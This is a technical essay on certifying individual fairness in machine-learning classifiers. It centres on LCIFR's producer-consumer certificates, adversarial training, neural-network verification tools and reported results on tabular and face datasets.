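Let z = f(x) be the representation of a person x. The producer computes ε, the largest l-infinity distance from z to the representation of anyone in x's similar set. The consumer's classifier h gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest one. If the consumer proves that one label y scores higher than every other label everywhere in the box of radius ε around z, then everyone similar to x receives the same decision as x.

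The proof is short:

1. Take anyone in the similar set of x, and call this person x′.
2. By the definition of ε, f(x′) is at most ε away from z, so it lies in the box.
3. Label y has the highest score throughout the box, so the classifier assigns y to x′.
4. The centre z is also in the box, so the classifier assigns y to x as well. The two decisions are equal.

These steps apply to a similar set of any size, any rule φ, and any method of training the two networks. Training only affects how often the consumer's proof succeeds. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* uses mixed-integer linear programs, which a later section explains, to obtain both ε and the proof about the classifier. The same argument works with other tools. LASSI, a method for images from *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, describes similar people with a generative model and bounds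 their distance in the representation by randomised smoothing, which combines a network's outputs on many noisy copies of an input. The downstream classifier still needs a proof of local robustness.

In stating the theorem, Ruoss and colleagues mistakenly call y the "true label", meaning what actually happened, such as whether the applicant repaid. Their proof sets y equal to M(x), the decision of the complete model. The theorem holds on either reading, but the true-label version could never certify a person whom the classifier misclassifies, because the centre of the box already has the wrong label. If a bank refuses a woman who would have repaid, and also refuses everyone similar to her, its decision is an error but not individually unfair.

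The reported results are consistent only with the version that uses the predicted label. On a census dataset, under a rule that ignores gender, LCIFR certified 100% of the test individuals but classified only 83.1% of them correctly. If the version with true labels had been used, the certified rate could not have exceeded the accuracy.

### The agreed radius δ and the measured radius ε

The training radius δ is a target. After training the encoder, the producer measures the certified radius ε for an individual person. This radius may be larger or smaller than δ because training can miss its target, especially for people who were not in the training data.

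If ε is at most δ, the consumer trained for a box at least as large as the one that matters. If ε is larger than δ, part of the similar set may lie outside the region for which the consumer trained, but a certificate is still possible. The classifier with weights (2, −1) from the previous section gives the person at (0.5, 0.2) a score of 0.8, which can fall by up to 3 × ε within her box. If δ was 0.1, the consumer can still certify her at ε = 0.2, where the lowest score is 0.2, but not at ε = 0.3, where the lowest score is −0.1. The cut-off for her under this classifier is ε = 0.8 / 3, or about 0.267, which does not depend on δ.

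Choosing δ involves a compromise. A small δ makes the condition harder for the encoder to meet, so many people end up with an ε above δ. A large δ makes the condition easy to meet, but the consumer then has to keep its decisions constant over boxes much larger than most people's similar sets require, which can reduce accuracy.

### Fair people without a certificate

A failed proof does not mean that anyone was treated unfairly. Suppose the people similar to the applicant at (0.5, 0.2) all lie on the line segment z + t(1, 1), with t between −0.3 and 0.3. They differ from her by the same amount in both coordinates. Their scores are

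2 × (0.5 + t) − (0.2 + t) = 0.8 + t

so the lowest is 0.5 and all of them get the loan. The smallest l-infinity box around z that contains the segment has radius 0.3, however, and its worst corner is (0.2, 0.5), with a score of −0.1. The consumer can't certify her, because of a point that represents nobody similar to her.

The box also has the same width in every direction, even when the similar set does not. LCIFR calculates the largest deviation in each coordinate but passes on only the largest of these. If the deviations were 0.3 in the first coordinate and 0.05 in the second, the score could fall by at most 2 × 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.65 and would stay positive. The single radius of 0.3 allows a fall of 0.9. The producer could pass on the whole list without extra computation, and this would certify more people, but the consumer would learn a little more about the similar set.

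Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that certificates generally cover fewer people than the model treats fairly. They accept this so that the consumer can work without knowing the similarity rule or the applicant's original data. Adversarial training recovers some of the lost certificates. In the worked example of the previous section, one update at the corner (0.2, 0.5) made the whole box of radius 0.3 safe. But the consumer then adjusts its classifier for a point that may not correspond to any similar person.

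### Equal decisions and correct decisions

Individual fairness requires the same decision for everyone in the similar set, whereas the adversarial loss rewards correct decisions. If the highest loss in the box is low enough, all decisions there are both correct and the same, so reducing the loss to that level also achieves fairness. When the classifier is wrong about someone, the two goals can conflict.

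Suppose the applicant at (0.5, 0.2) defaulted. With weights (2, −1), the scores in her box of radius 0.1 run from 0.5 to 1.1, so everyone there gets a loan and fairness holds. But the adversarial loss is 1.39, compared with 0.47 if she had repaid. One update at the worst point, again with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to about (1.55, −1.08) and lowers her score to 0.56. The radius of the largest box in which the decision stays constant shrinks from 0.267 to 0.213. While she is on the wrong side of the boundary, training tends to move her closer to it and make her decision less stable.

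TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, separates the two goals. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the robust error, the share of examples for which some point in the box gets the wrong label. They split it into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which counts examples that the classifier gets right but that have a decision boundary inside their box. Their training loss has a term for each part:

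L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ in the box of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f is now the classifier being trained. The first term compares the prediction at x with the true label. The second compares the predictions at x and x′, and λ sets the balance between them. Since x itself gives the second term its lowest value, with a gradient of zero, the search starts from a slightly shifted point.

The second term is much closer to what fairness requires. Its value for the applicant above is the same whether she repaid or defaulted, and since it needs no labels, a bank could also apply it to people it once refused, for whom it has no repayment data. Ruoss and colleagues used the ordinary adversarial loss.

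Zhang, Xing and colleagues also give an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into short intervals of length *r* whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. The most accurate classifier makes no ordinary errors, but every point is within distance *r* of a boundary, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% error on both measures. As λ falls towards zero, TRADES moves from the accurate classifier to the constant one.

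The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is less extreme on real data. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raising the weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On the easier MNIST digits, accuracy under attack rose from 91.1% to 95.7% and clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a percentage point. With a larger CIFAR-10 network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack and 84.9% on clean images, while the method of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.0% and 87.3%.

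### Why a tolerance rule can't hold for everyone

The first section used a chain of ages to show that a rule with a numerical tolerance leaves a classifier little room to treat people differently. The same argument works more generally. A population is connected if any two possible people are linked by a series of possible people, each similar to the next. If a classifier is individually fair at every possible person, each person in the series gets the same decision as the next, so the first and last get the same decision too. This holds for any two people, so everyone gets the same decision. With a tolerance of 0.3 standard deviations, it takes only 14 steps to get from an income two standard deviations below average to one two standard deviations above.

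Conversely, if a classifier ever gives two different decisions, the decision must change somewhere in the series, and the classifier is not individually fair to either of the two people next to that change. No encoder can prevent this, because the argument covers the whole model, from a person's original data to the decision.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, note that no classifier can be locally robust everywhere unless it is "entirely degenerate". Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove a version of this limit for the Lipschitz definition of fairness. On a convex set of people, any deterministic classifier that makes both decisions gives opposite decisions to some pairs of people who are arbitrarily close to each other.

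Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that attempts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". They fit a linear classifier to five points on a line, and its decision changes at about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.7, so checking only the training data would suggest that the classifier is robust for every radius below 0.0054, although at 0.6946 it is not robust for any radius. They are right that checking a sample cannot guarantee robustness for everyone else. But an LCIFR certificate concerns one particular person, and it stays valid even if the classifier treats someone else unfairly.

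The argument also fails when the population is not connected, as under the rule "same in everything but race". Izza and Marques-Silva note that features with discrete values avoid the problem if the tolerance is smaller than the gap between neighbouring values. For example, if a dataset records age in whole years and the tolerance is six months, no two people of different ages count as similar. One of Ruoss and colleagues' rules also breaks the chain. It compares two people only if both are below 37 or both are above it, so a classifier may treat a 36-year-old and a 38-year-old differently without violating the rule.

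For connected populations, what matters in practice is how many people are near the boundary. With weights (2, −1) and a certified radius of 0.1 for everyone, people whose scores lie between −0.3 and 0.3 have no certificate. If scores were spread evenly from −3 to 3, that would be 10% of the population. A good encoder and classifier place the boundary where there are few people. Leino and colleagues prove that two points with different decisions, both locally robust at radius *r*, must be more than 2*r* apart, since otherwise their boxes would share a point. Certified people who get the loan are therefore always more than 2*r* from certified people who don't.

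Leino and colleagues make a guarantee that holds everywhere by giving their network an extra output, "not certifiably robust", which it returns near the decision boundary. A bank could similarly automate only the decisions that are certified robust and send the other applicants to a loan officer. Two similar applicants could still be treated differently, with one getting a loan immediately and the other waiting for a review. The definition Leino and colleagues use allows this, but the second applicant might not think it fair.

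Another option is to randomize decisions, as Dwork and colleagues did in their original definition. If one applicant has a 52% chance of a loan and a similar one has 50%, their chances are nearly equal. Wu and colleagues prove that no method preserves fairness better than drawing a single random threshold and applying it to everybody. These two applicants then get different decisions only if the threshold falls between 50% and 52%, which happens 2% of the time. With a separate draw for each applicant, they would get different decisions half the time. But a single threshold makes the bank's overall approval rate vary more from one draw to the next. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise based on locality-sensitive hashing, a technique that tends to put nearby points in the same group. It keeps the overall results close to the intended ones with a modest loss of fairness. All these guarantees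 apply to the chances before the draw. Once the bank has drawn, the classifier is deterministic again, and some similar people get different decisions.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, extend the result to applicants who improve their features to qualify. Suppose a bank requires a credit score of 600, and applicants find it worthwhile to raise their scores by at most 20 points. Someone at 580 raises her score and gets the loan, while someone at 579 does neither. Zuo and Khalili prove, under mild conditions, that any fixed threshold creates such a jump in both the decisions and the applicants' costs of improving. Choosing the threshold at random avoids the jump if the probability is spread thinly enough over the possible thresholds, and they find the most accurate such distribution by linear programming.

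### What the consumer takes on trust

The theorem assumes that ε is correct, which the consumer cannot check. In the example with weights (2, −1), suppose the true ε is 0.3 but the producer reports 0.1. The consumer finds that the lowest score in the smaller box is 0.5 and issues a certificate. The calculation is correct, but someone similar to the applicant may have a representation at (0.2, 0.5), where the bank refuses.

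An encoder that violates the rule is less dangerous if the producer still measures honestly. Because the encoder scatters similar people widely, every measured ε is large and the consumer's proofs fail. Honest measurement does not protect against an encoder that satisfies the rule but discriminates through an attribute the rule permits, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. It also does not help if the regulator wrote a bad rule, or if the model treats everybody equally badly.

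A regulator could recompute ε, but only with access to the encoder and to people's original data. Zero-knowledge proofs might remove part of this requirement. They prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a company can prove a property of its model without disclosing the weights. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) does this for the fairness of fully connected networks, the type that LCIFR uses. *FairZK* (2025) works from the model's parameters and some aggregate information about the inputs, and it produced a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Both systems prove the fairness of a complete model, whereas LCIFR would need a proof about the encoder alone, showing that the ε the producer sent with each representation is large enough to cover that person's similar set.

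## What formal verification of trained models shows

To apply the certificate theorem to a person, the producer must find the certified radius ε, and the consumer must prove that its classifier's decision is constant in the box of that radius. Ruoss and colleagues do both with mixed-integer linear programs, then count the people in a test set for whom the proof succeeds.

### How a solver computes a certificate

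A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers, so it can express yes-or-no choices. Solvers try the choices and drop any combination that provably can't beat the best answer so far. They return the exact maximum, but in the worst case each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the work.

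Suppose two applicants count as similar if their incomes differ by at most 0.3 and all their other attributes match, except that racial group may differ. For an applicant with income 0.4 in group 1, the program's constraints allow a similar applicant x′ to have any income between 0.1 and 0.7 and a group variable of 0 or 1. If race had several categories, each would need its own 0-or-1 variable, and these would have to sum to 1, which rules out mixtures of races. A rule of the form "A or B" needs two more variables, each equal to 1 exactly when its half of the rule holds, with a sum of at least 1.

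The encoder comes next. Take a tiny one with a single ReLU unit h (the numbers are invented):

a = income + 0.5 × group − 0.6, and h = max(a, 0)

z = (0.35 + 0.5 × h, 0.26 − 0.2 × h)

The applicant has a = 0.3, which puts her at (0.5, 0.2), the same point as in earlier examples. Among the people similar to her, a ranges from −0.5 to 0.6, so the unit may be on or off. The program records which with a 0-or-1 variable i and four inequalities:

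h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ 0.6 × i, h ≤ a + 0.5 × (1 − i)

These constraints force h = a when i = 1 and h = 0 when i = 0. The encoding comes from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake and is exact for any ReLU network. A unit that is always on or always off across the similar set needs no extra variable.

The solver then finds the largest deviation in each coordinate of the representation. In this example, h can fall to 0 or rise to 0.6, so the first coordinate can move by 0.15 and the second by 0.06. The larger of these, 0.15, is ε. LCIFR's representation has 20 coordinates, so the producer solves 20 programs per person and keeps the largest result.

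For the consumer's half, the solver takes each rival label and finds the maximum, over the box, of its score minus the chosen label's score. The person gets a certificate if every maximum is below zero. A logistic regression doesn't need a solver, because the worst-margin formula gives the answer. With weights (2, −1), the applicant's score of 0.8 can fall only to 0.8 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.35, which is still above zero, so everyone similar to her gets the loan too.

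### Results on six tabular datasets

Ruoss and colleagues tested LCIFR on six public datasets. The last column below gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common class, which is perfectly fair under every rule.

| Dataset | Prediction | Test cases | Ignored by the category rule | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 (1994 US census) | 15,060 | Gender | 75.4% |
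| COMPAS | New offence within two years | 1,056 | Race | 55.6% |
| Crime | Violent crime above or below the median | 399 | State | 50.4% |
| German | Good or bad credit risk | 200 | Gender | 71.0% |
| Health | Ten-year mortality, from insurance records | 43,683 | Gender and age | 68.0% |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | 17,205 | Race and gender | 73.7% |

The "individuals" in Crime are communities, not people.

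There were five kinds of similarity rule. The noise rule allows numerical features to differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations, the category rule ignores the features listed in the table, and the combined rule does both. The conditional rule sets different tolerances above and below a threshold, such as age 37. The last rule, used only for Law School, ranks students by grades within their own racial group, white or non-white. Two students from different groups count as similar if their ranks differ by less than 24, even when their grades are far apart.

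The encoder had one hidden layer of 20 neurons, except on Law School, where it had none. The consumer used logistic regression. The fairness weight γ was 10 for Adult, Crime and German, 1 for COMPAS and Health, and 0.1 for Law School. As a baseline, Ruoss and colleagues set γ to 0 and trained both networks in the ordinary way. The combined rule is the strictest of the three main rules, and it gave these results (baseline → LCIFR):

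| Dataset | Certified rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% → 97.6% | 83.3% → 81.3% | 74.7% → 70.8% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% → 75.6% | 65.6% → 63.7% | 64.9% → 62.5% |
| Crime | 6.2% → 63.3% | 84.4% → 81.5% | 84.4% → 81.7% |
| German | 68.0% → 95.5% | 76.0% → 70.0% | 69.2% → 49.8% |
| Health | 24.7% → 97.3% | 80.7% → 80.7% | 77.2% → 76.5% |
| Law School | 11.6% → 28.9% | 84.4% → 84.5% | 76.1% → 75.5% |

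LCIFR raised the certified rate in all 22 combinations of dataset and rule, by 9.1 to 72.6 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 6 points on German under the combined rule and by at most 3 points elsewhere. The category rule was the easiest to satisfy, as expected of a rule that sorts people into separate clusters. LCIFR certified every test case on four datasets and 99.8% on Health under this rule, and accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the baseline.

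Law School is the exception, with LCIFR certifying only 51.1% of students under the category rule and 28.9% under the combined one. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the small γ, which enforces the rule only weakly. That is plausible, but the missing hidden layer may also have contributed.

The proof can fail even for communities that the model treats fairly, so the baseline's 6.2% on Crime does not mean that an ordinary model treats the other 94% unfairly. Ruoss and colleagues report only how often the proofs succeeded. A search for counterexamples among the remaining cases would have shown how many were truly unfair.

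LCIFR changes the encoder's loss and also adds adversarial training of the consumer, so these figures also can't show how much each change contributed. The next section covers an experiment that compares results with and without adversarial training.

### How close some models come to a constant guess

On the German dataset, LCIFR under the combined rule was one percentage point less accurate than always answering "good risk". Its balanced accuracy was 49.8%, so it barely distinguished good risks from bad ones, and its certified rate of 95.5% therefore has no practical value.

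Balanced accuracy on the German dataset also fell from 69.6% to 60.8% under the noise rule and to 61.8% under the conditional rule, so Ruoss and colleagues are too generous in calling the case above the only one in which it fell more than slightly. Each figure is rough because the test set has only 200 people, but balanced accuracy fell in every German result with a numerical tolerance. German had only 640 training examples and the highest γ. On Crime, the classifier defaulted to the majority class once γ went above 10, and this may happen at a lower γ on a dataset as small as German.

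On the other five datasets, the models kept most of their ability to tell the classes apart. The largest loss was on Adult, where they lost 3.9 points under the combined rule, about twice their loss in plain accuracy.

A second experiment tested whether one representation can serve several consumers. Ruoss and colleagues removed patients' main diagnosis groups from the Health data and trained the encoder together with a decoder. The consumer then trained classifiers for the original task and for five diagnosis groups the producer had not trained for, again under the combined rule.

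| Task | Constant guess | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Certified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (mortality) | 68.0% | 73.8% | 63.9% | 96.9% |
| MSC2A3 | 61.9% | 73.7% | 70.8% | 86.1% |
| METAB3 | 65.1% | 75.4% | 68.5% | 93.6% |
| ARTHSPIN | 67.9% | 75.4% | 66.0% | 93.7% |
| NEUMENT | 71.4% | 73.8% | 58.9% | 97.1% |
| RESPR4 | 72.5% | 72.4% | 56.0% | 98.4% |

The certificates carry over to new tasks, but a certified rate means little without the balanced accuracy. Among the five new tasks, those with lower balanced accuracy always had higher certified rates. When a classifier gives nearly everybody the same answer, few people are near its decision boundary, so nearly everybody gets a certificate. On RESPR4, which had the highest certified rate of all, the classifier did no better than a constant guess.

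### Running time and larger networks

On a desktop computer, the average time to compute a certificate ranged from 0.02 seconds for Law School to 1.23 seconds for Crime. This is fast enough to check each decision as it is made, but the networks were tiny. Ruoss and colleagues also trained an encoder with 200 hidden neurons and 200 coordinates on Adult, under the noise rule. The exact solver certified 92.6% of people but took 31.9 seconds for each.

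They then let the on/off variables take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into an ordinary linear program. In the example above, an input of a = 0 should give h = 0, but the relaxed program allows any value up to about 0.27. The relaxation can overestimate ε but never underestimate it, so a certificate is still a proof. It certified 91.4% in 1.13 seconds per person, which is 1.2 points lower than the MILP but 28 times as fast.

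Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools that competed on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%). It uses a graphics processor to compute linear upper and lower bounds for each layer and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108.

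One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, closely resembles the consumer's half of LCIFR. Its developers took sentences such as medical questions, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier must show that a classifier with 128 hidden units gives the same label throughout the smallest box that contains all the rewordings. Each of the 1,080 checks has a limit of 20 seconds. The developers built each box around a sample of rewordings, so another rewording could fall outside it, whereas an LCIFR box provably contains the whole similar set.

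Large image classifiers are still hard to verify completely. One benchmark uses six networks that its proposer had trained for robustness proofs, yet α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Verifiers also have bugs. The competition's organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to output proofs of their positive verdicts that others could check.

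Network size should no longer be a serious obstacle for tabular data of the kind LCIFR used. These tools would also work for the producer's half. The competition's format allows a property to cover several boxes at once, so a producer could describe a set of similar individuals with one box per combination of categories and test values of ε one at a time.

### One person or everybody

All the certificates so far are local. A global certificate would show that a network treats every possible person fairly. Zhang and Sun report that Biswas and Rajan tried to obtain such proofs with their verifier, Fairify, for 25 existing classifiers across three tasks, under a rule that ignores sensitive features. Fairify showed that 19 were unfair, left 6 undecided and verified none.

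That finding is compatible with the much better-sounding result for the LCIFR baseline, an ordinary model that was certified as fair for 79.9% of the Adult test set under a rule that ignores gender. The networks were different, but both findings could hold for the same network, because one pair of possible people is enough to refute global fairness, however unlikely either is to apply for anything. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, give the example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. Global proofs also take a lot of computation because there are so many possible people. According to Wicker and colleagues, one method that trains for global guarantees needed up to 12 hours on several graphics processors for a network with 32 hidden units.

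Networks that have not learned much yet are easier to verify. Zhang and Sun note that global fairness is relatively simple to verify while accuracy is not yet a concern, which fits the pattern in the Health results.

The verification competition's old standard format could not express global fairness. The property compares two people, so a verifier has to analyze two runs of the same network, and that format allowed only one. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows several, but none of that year's benchmarks tested fairness.

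A lender that computes a local certificate with every decision checks every applicant, so it doesn't strictly need a global certificate. It can't guarantee fairness in advance, but it can estimate what share of future decisions will be certified. On Adult, the certified rate of 97.6% among 15,060 people has a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point, provided that future applicants resemble those in the test set.

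### Guarantees for populations that shift

Future applicants may well differ from past ones, so Wicker and colleagues certify a bound on the average fairness violation that holds for every population close to the observed one. They define a person's violation as the largest change in the network's output among people within a set distance of that person. They measure closeness between populations by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the observed people must be altered to produce the other population.

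The method avoids MILPs to save time. It encloses the people similar to a given person in a box whose width can vary by feature, then computes lower and upper limits for every unit, layer by layer. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. To cover shifted populations, the method enlarges the boxes, with a cap on the average enlargement, and searches for the way to divide this enlargement among people that gives the highest total.

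They trained networks with two layers of 256 units on US census data, with gender as the protected attribute. On the task of predicting income, these were the results, where a violation of 1 is the largest possible:

| Training | Accuracy | Bound on average violation | Same, worst nearby population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender column removed | 82.0% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial search (the method of Yurochkin and colleagues) | 78.2% | 0.895 | 0.995 |
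| Penalty on the local bound | 77.1% | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Penalty on the bound for shifted populations | 72.5% | 0.002 | 0.042 |

In the second row, training against a search for bad cases reduced accuracy by almost four points, and the fast verifier could prove almost nothing about the resulting network. The network may still have been reasonably fair, since layer-by-layer bounds are loose unless training keeps them tight. On a second task, predicting employment, the same method brought the bound down to 0.247. LCIFR largely avoids the problem of loose bounds by using an exact solver, a small encoder and logistic regression.

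A bound on the average is also a weak guarantee for individuals, because an average of 0.042 would allow about 4% of people to suffer the largest possible violation. Wicker and colleagues computed the bound from a sample of 1,000 people. By their formula, a sample of that size leaves a possible error of up to 0.043 at 95% confidence, which is as large as the bound itself. The true error is probably smaller, because the formula assumes nothing about how the violations vary.

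The method can handle networks with up to 4,096 neurons in under an hour on a laptop, although the bounds loosen as networks grow. Wicker and colleagues also trained networks on data from California and applied them to data from other states. Their lower bound on the worst case closely followed the worst violations they observed, while the upper bound was looser.

### Faces instead of table rows

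A rule such as "same in everything but skin tone" can't be written in terms of pixels. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2022) solves this with Glow, a generative model that converts a photograph into a list of numbers and back without loss. Its method, LASSI, finds the direction for pale skin by averaging the lists for photographs of people with pale skin, doing the same for people without it, and taking the difference between the two averages. Moving a face's list a limited distance in either direction along this line gives the similar set.

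The producer samples points on the line and trains the representation to bring the one that lands farthest from the original closer. It then uses randomised smoothing to bound how far any similar face can land from the original. The consumer also smooths its classifier and obtains a radius within which the decision can't change. If this radius exceeds the producer's bound, the person's decision is certified to be the same for every similar face. Because smoothing relies on random samples, the certificate holds only with high probability, but more sampling can bring that probability arbitrarily close to 1.

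LASSI uses the Euclidean norm to measure distance in the representation, and its consumer trains with random noise instead of adversarial examples. Its results are therefore evidence for dividing the work between producer and consumer, but not for l-infinity adversarial training.

The task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, was to predict whether someone is smiling. With skin tone as the sensitive attribute, only 0.6% of 312 test images could be certified after ordinary training, and 12.2% after training with extra images from the similar sets. LASSI raised this to 98.0%, while accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 85.9%. When skin tone, age and blond hair could all vary together, 86.5% of images could be certified with LASSI and none with ordinary training. On FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, LASSI's certified share was 90.8% when the task used three age ranges and 65.9% when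 it used all nine.

However, these results depend heavily on how the direction for skin tone is found. With a different method, the same experiment gave 34.0% for ordinary training, 90.3% with extra images and 98.8% for LASSI. LASSI's lead over training with extra images shrank from 86 percentage points to under 9. The certificates also cover only the faces that Glow can produce along the chosen direction, which may exclude other faces that an observer would consider similar.

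### Certificates from a secret network

FairProof, the zero-knowledge system from the previous section, lets a bank issue certificates to individual people while keeping its network secret. But *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that FairProof works only for networks with about 100 parameters. It goes through every possible pattern of active and inactive neurons, so the time to produce a proof grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

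Their own system, PANDA, first computes linear bounds for each layer outside the cryptographic proof, as fast verifiers do. It then proves cryptographically that the bounds are valid, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole calculation inside the proof. PANDA took just under four minutes to prove local robustness for a network with 2.9 million parameters, and checking the proof took ten seconds. On the safeNLP networks, which are closer in size to what an LCIFR consumer might use, proving took about 20 seconds and checking took under one second. On the only publicly available network from FairProof's own tests, PANDA took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof.

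Zhong and colleagues measured these times with versions of the protocols that don't yet hide the weights, and they estimate that full secrecy would slow the prover by a small constant factor. PANDA rounds all numbers to integers, so it proves a property of the rounded network.

PANDA proves robustness in an l-infinity box, which is exactly what an LCIFR consumer has to show. In principle, it could also prove the producer's half, because it can bound any weighted sum of a network's outputs over a box of inputs, including each coordinate of the representation. The producer would need one proof for each combination of the categories that may vary. Checking a PANDA proof, however, requires knowing the input at the centre of the box. For the producer's half, that input is the applicant's original data, which LCIFR keeps from the consumer, so a regulator or the applicant could check the proof but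 the bank, as the consumer, could not.

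## What changes when adversarial training is switched on

LCIFR's 2020 results combine the effects of the encoder's training and the classifier's adversarial training. The NeurIPS reviewer who pointed out that a decision boundary can run between similar people also asked Ruoss and colleagues for results from a logistic regression trained on the fair representation without adversarial training. Those results would show how much the classifier's adversarial training matters in practice.

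### Certified rates with and without it

Ruoss and colleagues made the comparison under the combined rule, using five datasets and five values of the fairness weight γ, from 0.001 to 10. For each of the 25 combinations, they trained the consumer's logistic regression once with adversarial training and once without.

The largest gain in certified rate was about 7 percentage points, with a 0.5-point fall in accuracy. The largest loss of accuracy was about 1 point, in a case where the certified rate rose by 2.9 points. Only these two extremes are reported, so the typical gain is unknown, and some of the other combinations may have gained nothing.

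Adversarial training made far more difference to a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units each. On the Health data, with γ at 1, it raised the certified rate from 34% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. In the test set of 43,683 people, about 16,000 more got a certificate, and the network made about 700 more wrong predictions. The solver is exact for networks of this kind, so the box around each person without a certificate did contain a point with the opposite decision, though perhaps not one that represents a real person.

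The evidence comes from one dataset, one rule, one value of γ and one small network. The test set is large enough to keep sampling error under half a point, but a network trained from another random start could have behaved differently, and Ruoss and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also don't give the training radius δ, so readers can't tell how demanding the adversarial training was.

The deeper network looks like a poor choice for a consumer who wants certificates. Ruoss and colleagues certified 97.3% of people with an adversarially trained logistic regression on the same data, with the same rule and γ. If Health was among the five datasets in the comparison, ordinary training would still have certified about 90%. The logistic regression was 80.7% accurate, but they give only the change in accuracy for the deeper network, so it is unclear whether the extra layers improved predictions.

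### Why logistic regression gained so little

Ruoss and colleagues explain the small gain by the smoothness of the decision boundary. A logistic regression has a flat boundary, with no bends that could reach into somebody's box. This is true, but a flat boundary can still pass close to many people. By the worst-margin formula, a person gets a certificate exactly when

ε < |score| / ‖w‖₁

where ε is her certified radius and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same factor changes nothing on the right-hand side. Adversarial training tends to shrink a linear classifier's weights, but shrinking them all in proportion produces no certificates. It has to change their relative sizes or move the boundary. In the earlier example with weights (2, −1), the right-hand side was 0.267. One ordinary update raised it to 0.288, and one update at the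 worst corner for δ = 0.3 raised it to 0.318.

A recent experiment shows that a linear classifier can gain much more than 7 points. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained a logistic regression and a network with 64 hidden units on the Adult census data, with and without PGD. They had no fair encoder and perturbed the data directly. Six numerical features could each move by up to 0.3 standard deviations while all categories stayed fixed, which is almost the same as LCIFR's noise rule. They then measured how many correct decisions an attack could flip. These are averages over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs for the flips:

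| Classifier | Training | Correct decisions flipped | Balanced accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 14.33% ± 0.68 | 76.45% |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial | 2.37% ± 0.26 | 74.02% |
| Network | Ordinary | 18.64% ± 0.28 | 78.27% |
| Network | Adversarial | 3.30% ± 0.67 | 77.53% |

The attack may have missed some of the network's flips, but it can't have missed any of the logistic regression's, because the gradient's signs never change and ten steps of 0.06 are enough to cross the whole box. Adversarial training therefore removed more than four fifths of the unstable decisions from a classifier with a flat boundary, even though the training search moved each feature by at most 0.10, a third of the distance used in the test.

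So flatness alone doesn't explain the small gain in LCIFR. The formula suggests another reason. In the census experiment, only the weights on the six numerical features made the classifier vulnerable, so training could shift its reliance to the other 96 coordinates, which the attack could not change. In an LCIFR representation, all 20 coordinates can move by δ, so training has no safe coordinates to shift to.

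Scale may matter too. At a low γ, training puts little pressure on the encoder to keep distances near δ. If the encoder spreads people over a much wider range, a box of radius δ hardly affects the classifier's training. At a high γ, the encoder has already made most people's ε small, so adversarial training of the classifier has less to add. Both explanations fit the published figures, but nobody has tested them on LCIFR.

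The deeper network can change in more ways under adversarial training because it has over 800 parameters, compared with 21 for a logistic regression on the same representation. Ordinary training penalises errors only at the training points, so the decision boundary can bend between them. Adversarial training also penalises errors in the boxes around those points, so it can straighten the bends with little loss of accuracy.

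Rivas and Frank also looked at group fairness, since the logistic regression predicted a high income for men more often than for women. Without an attack, adversarial training hardly changed this gap, which went from 18.95 to 18.48 percentage points. Under the strongest attack, the gap was 23.85 points after ordinary training and 19.18 after adversarial training, so adversarial training prevented most of the widening. It also lowered the share of high earners that the classifier recognised without an attack, from 61.6% to 57.6% among men and from 49.4% to 40.2% among women. Three runs are too few to measure the difference between those two falls precisely, but a lender should check whether the fall is larger for women.

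### How much of the work the encoder does

In the condition for a certificate, the producer can lower ε and the consumer can raise the right-hand side. The producer's part depends mainly on γ. Two other reviewers asked how the results vary with it, and Ruoss and colleagues answered with a series of runs on the Crime data, again under the combined rule:

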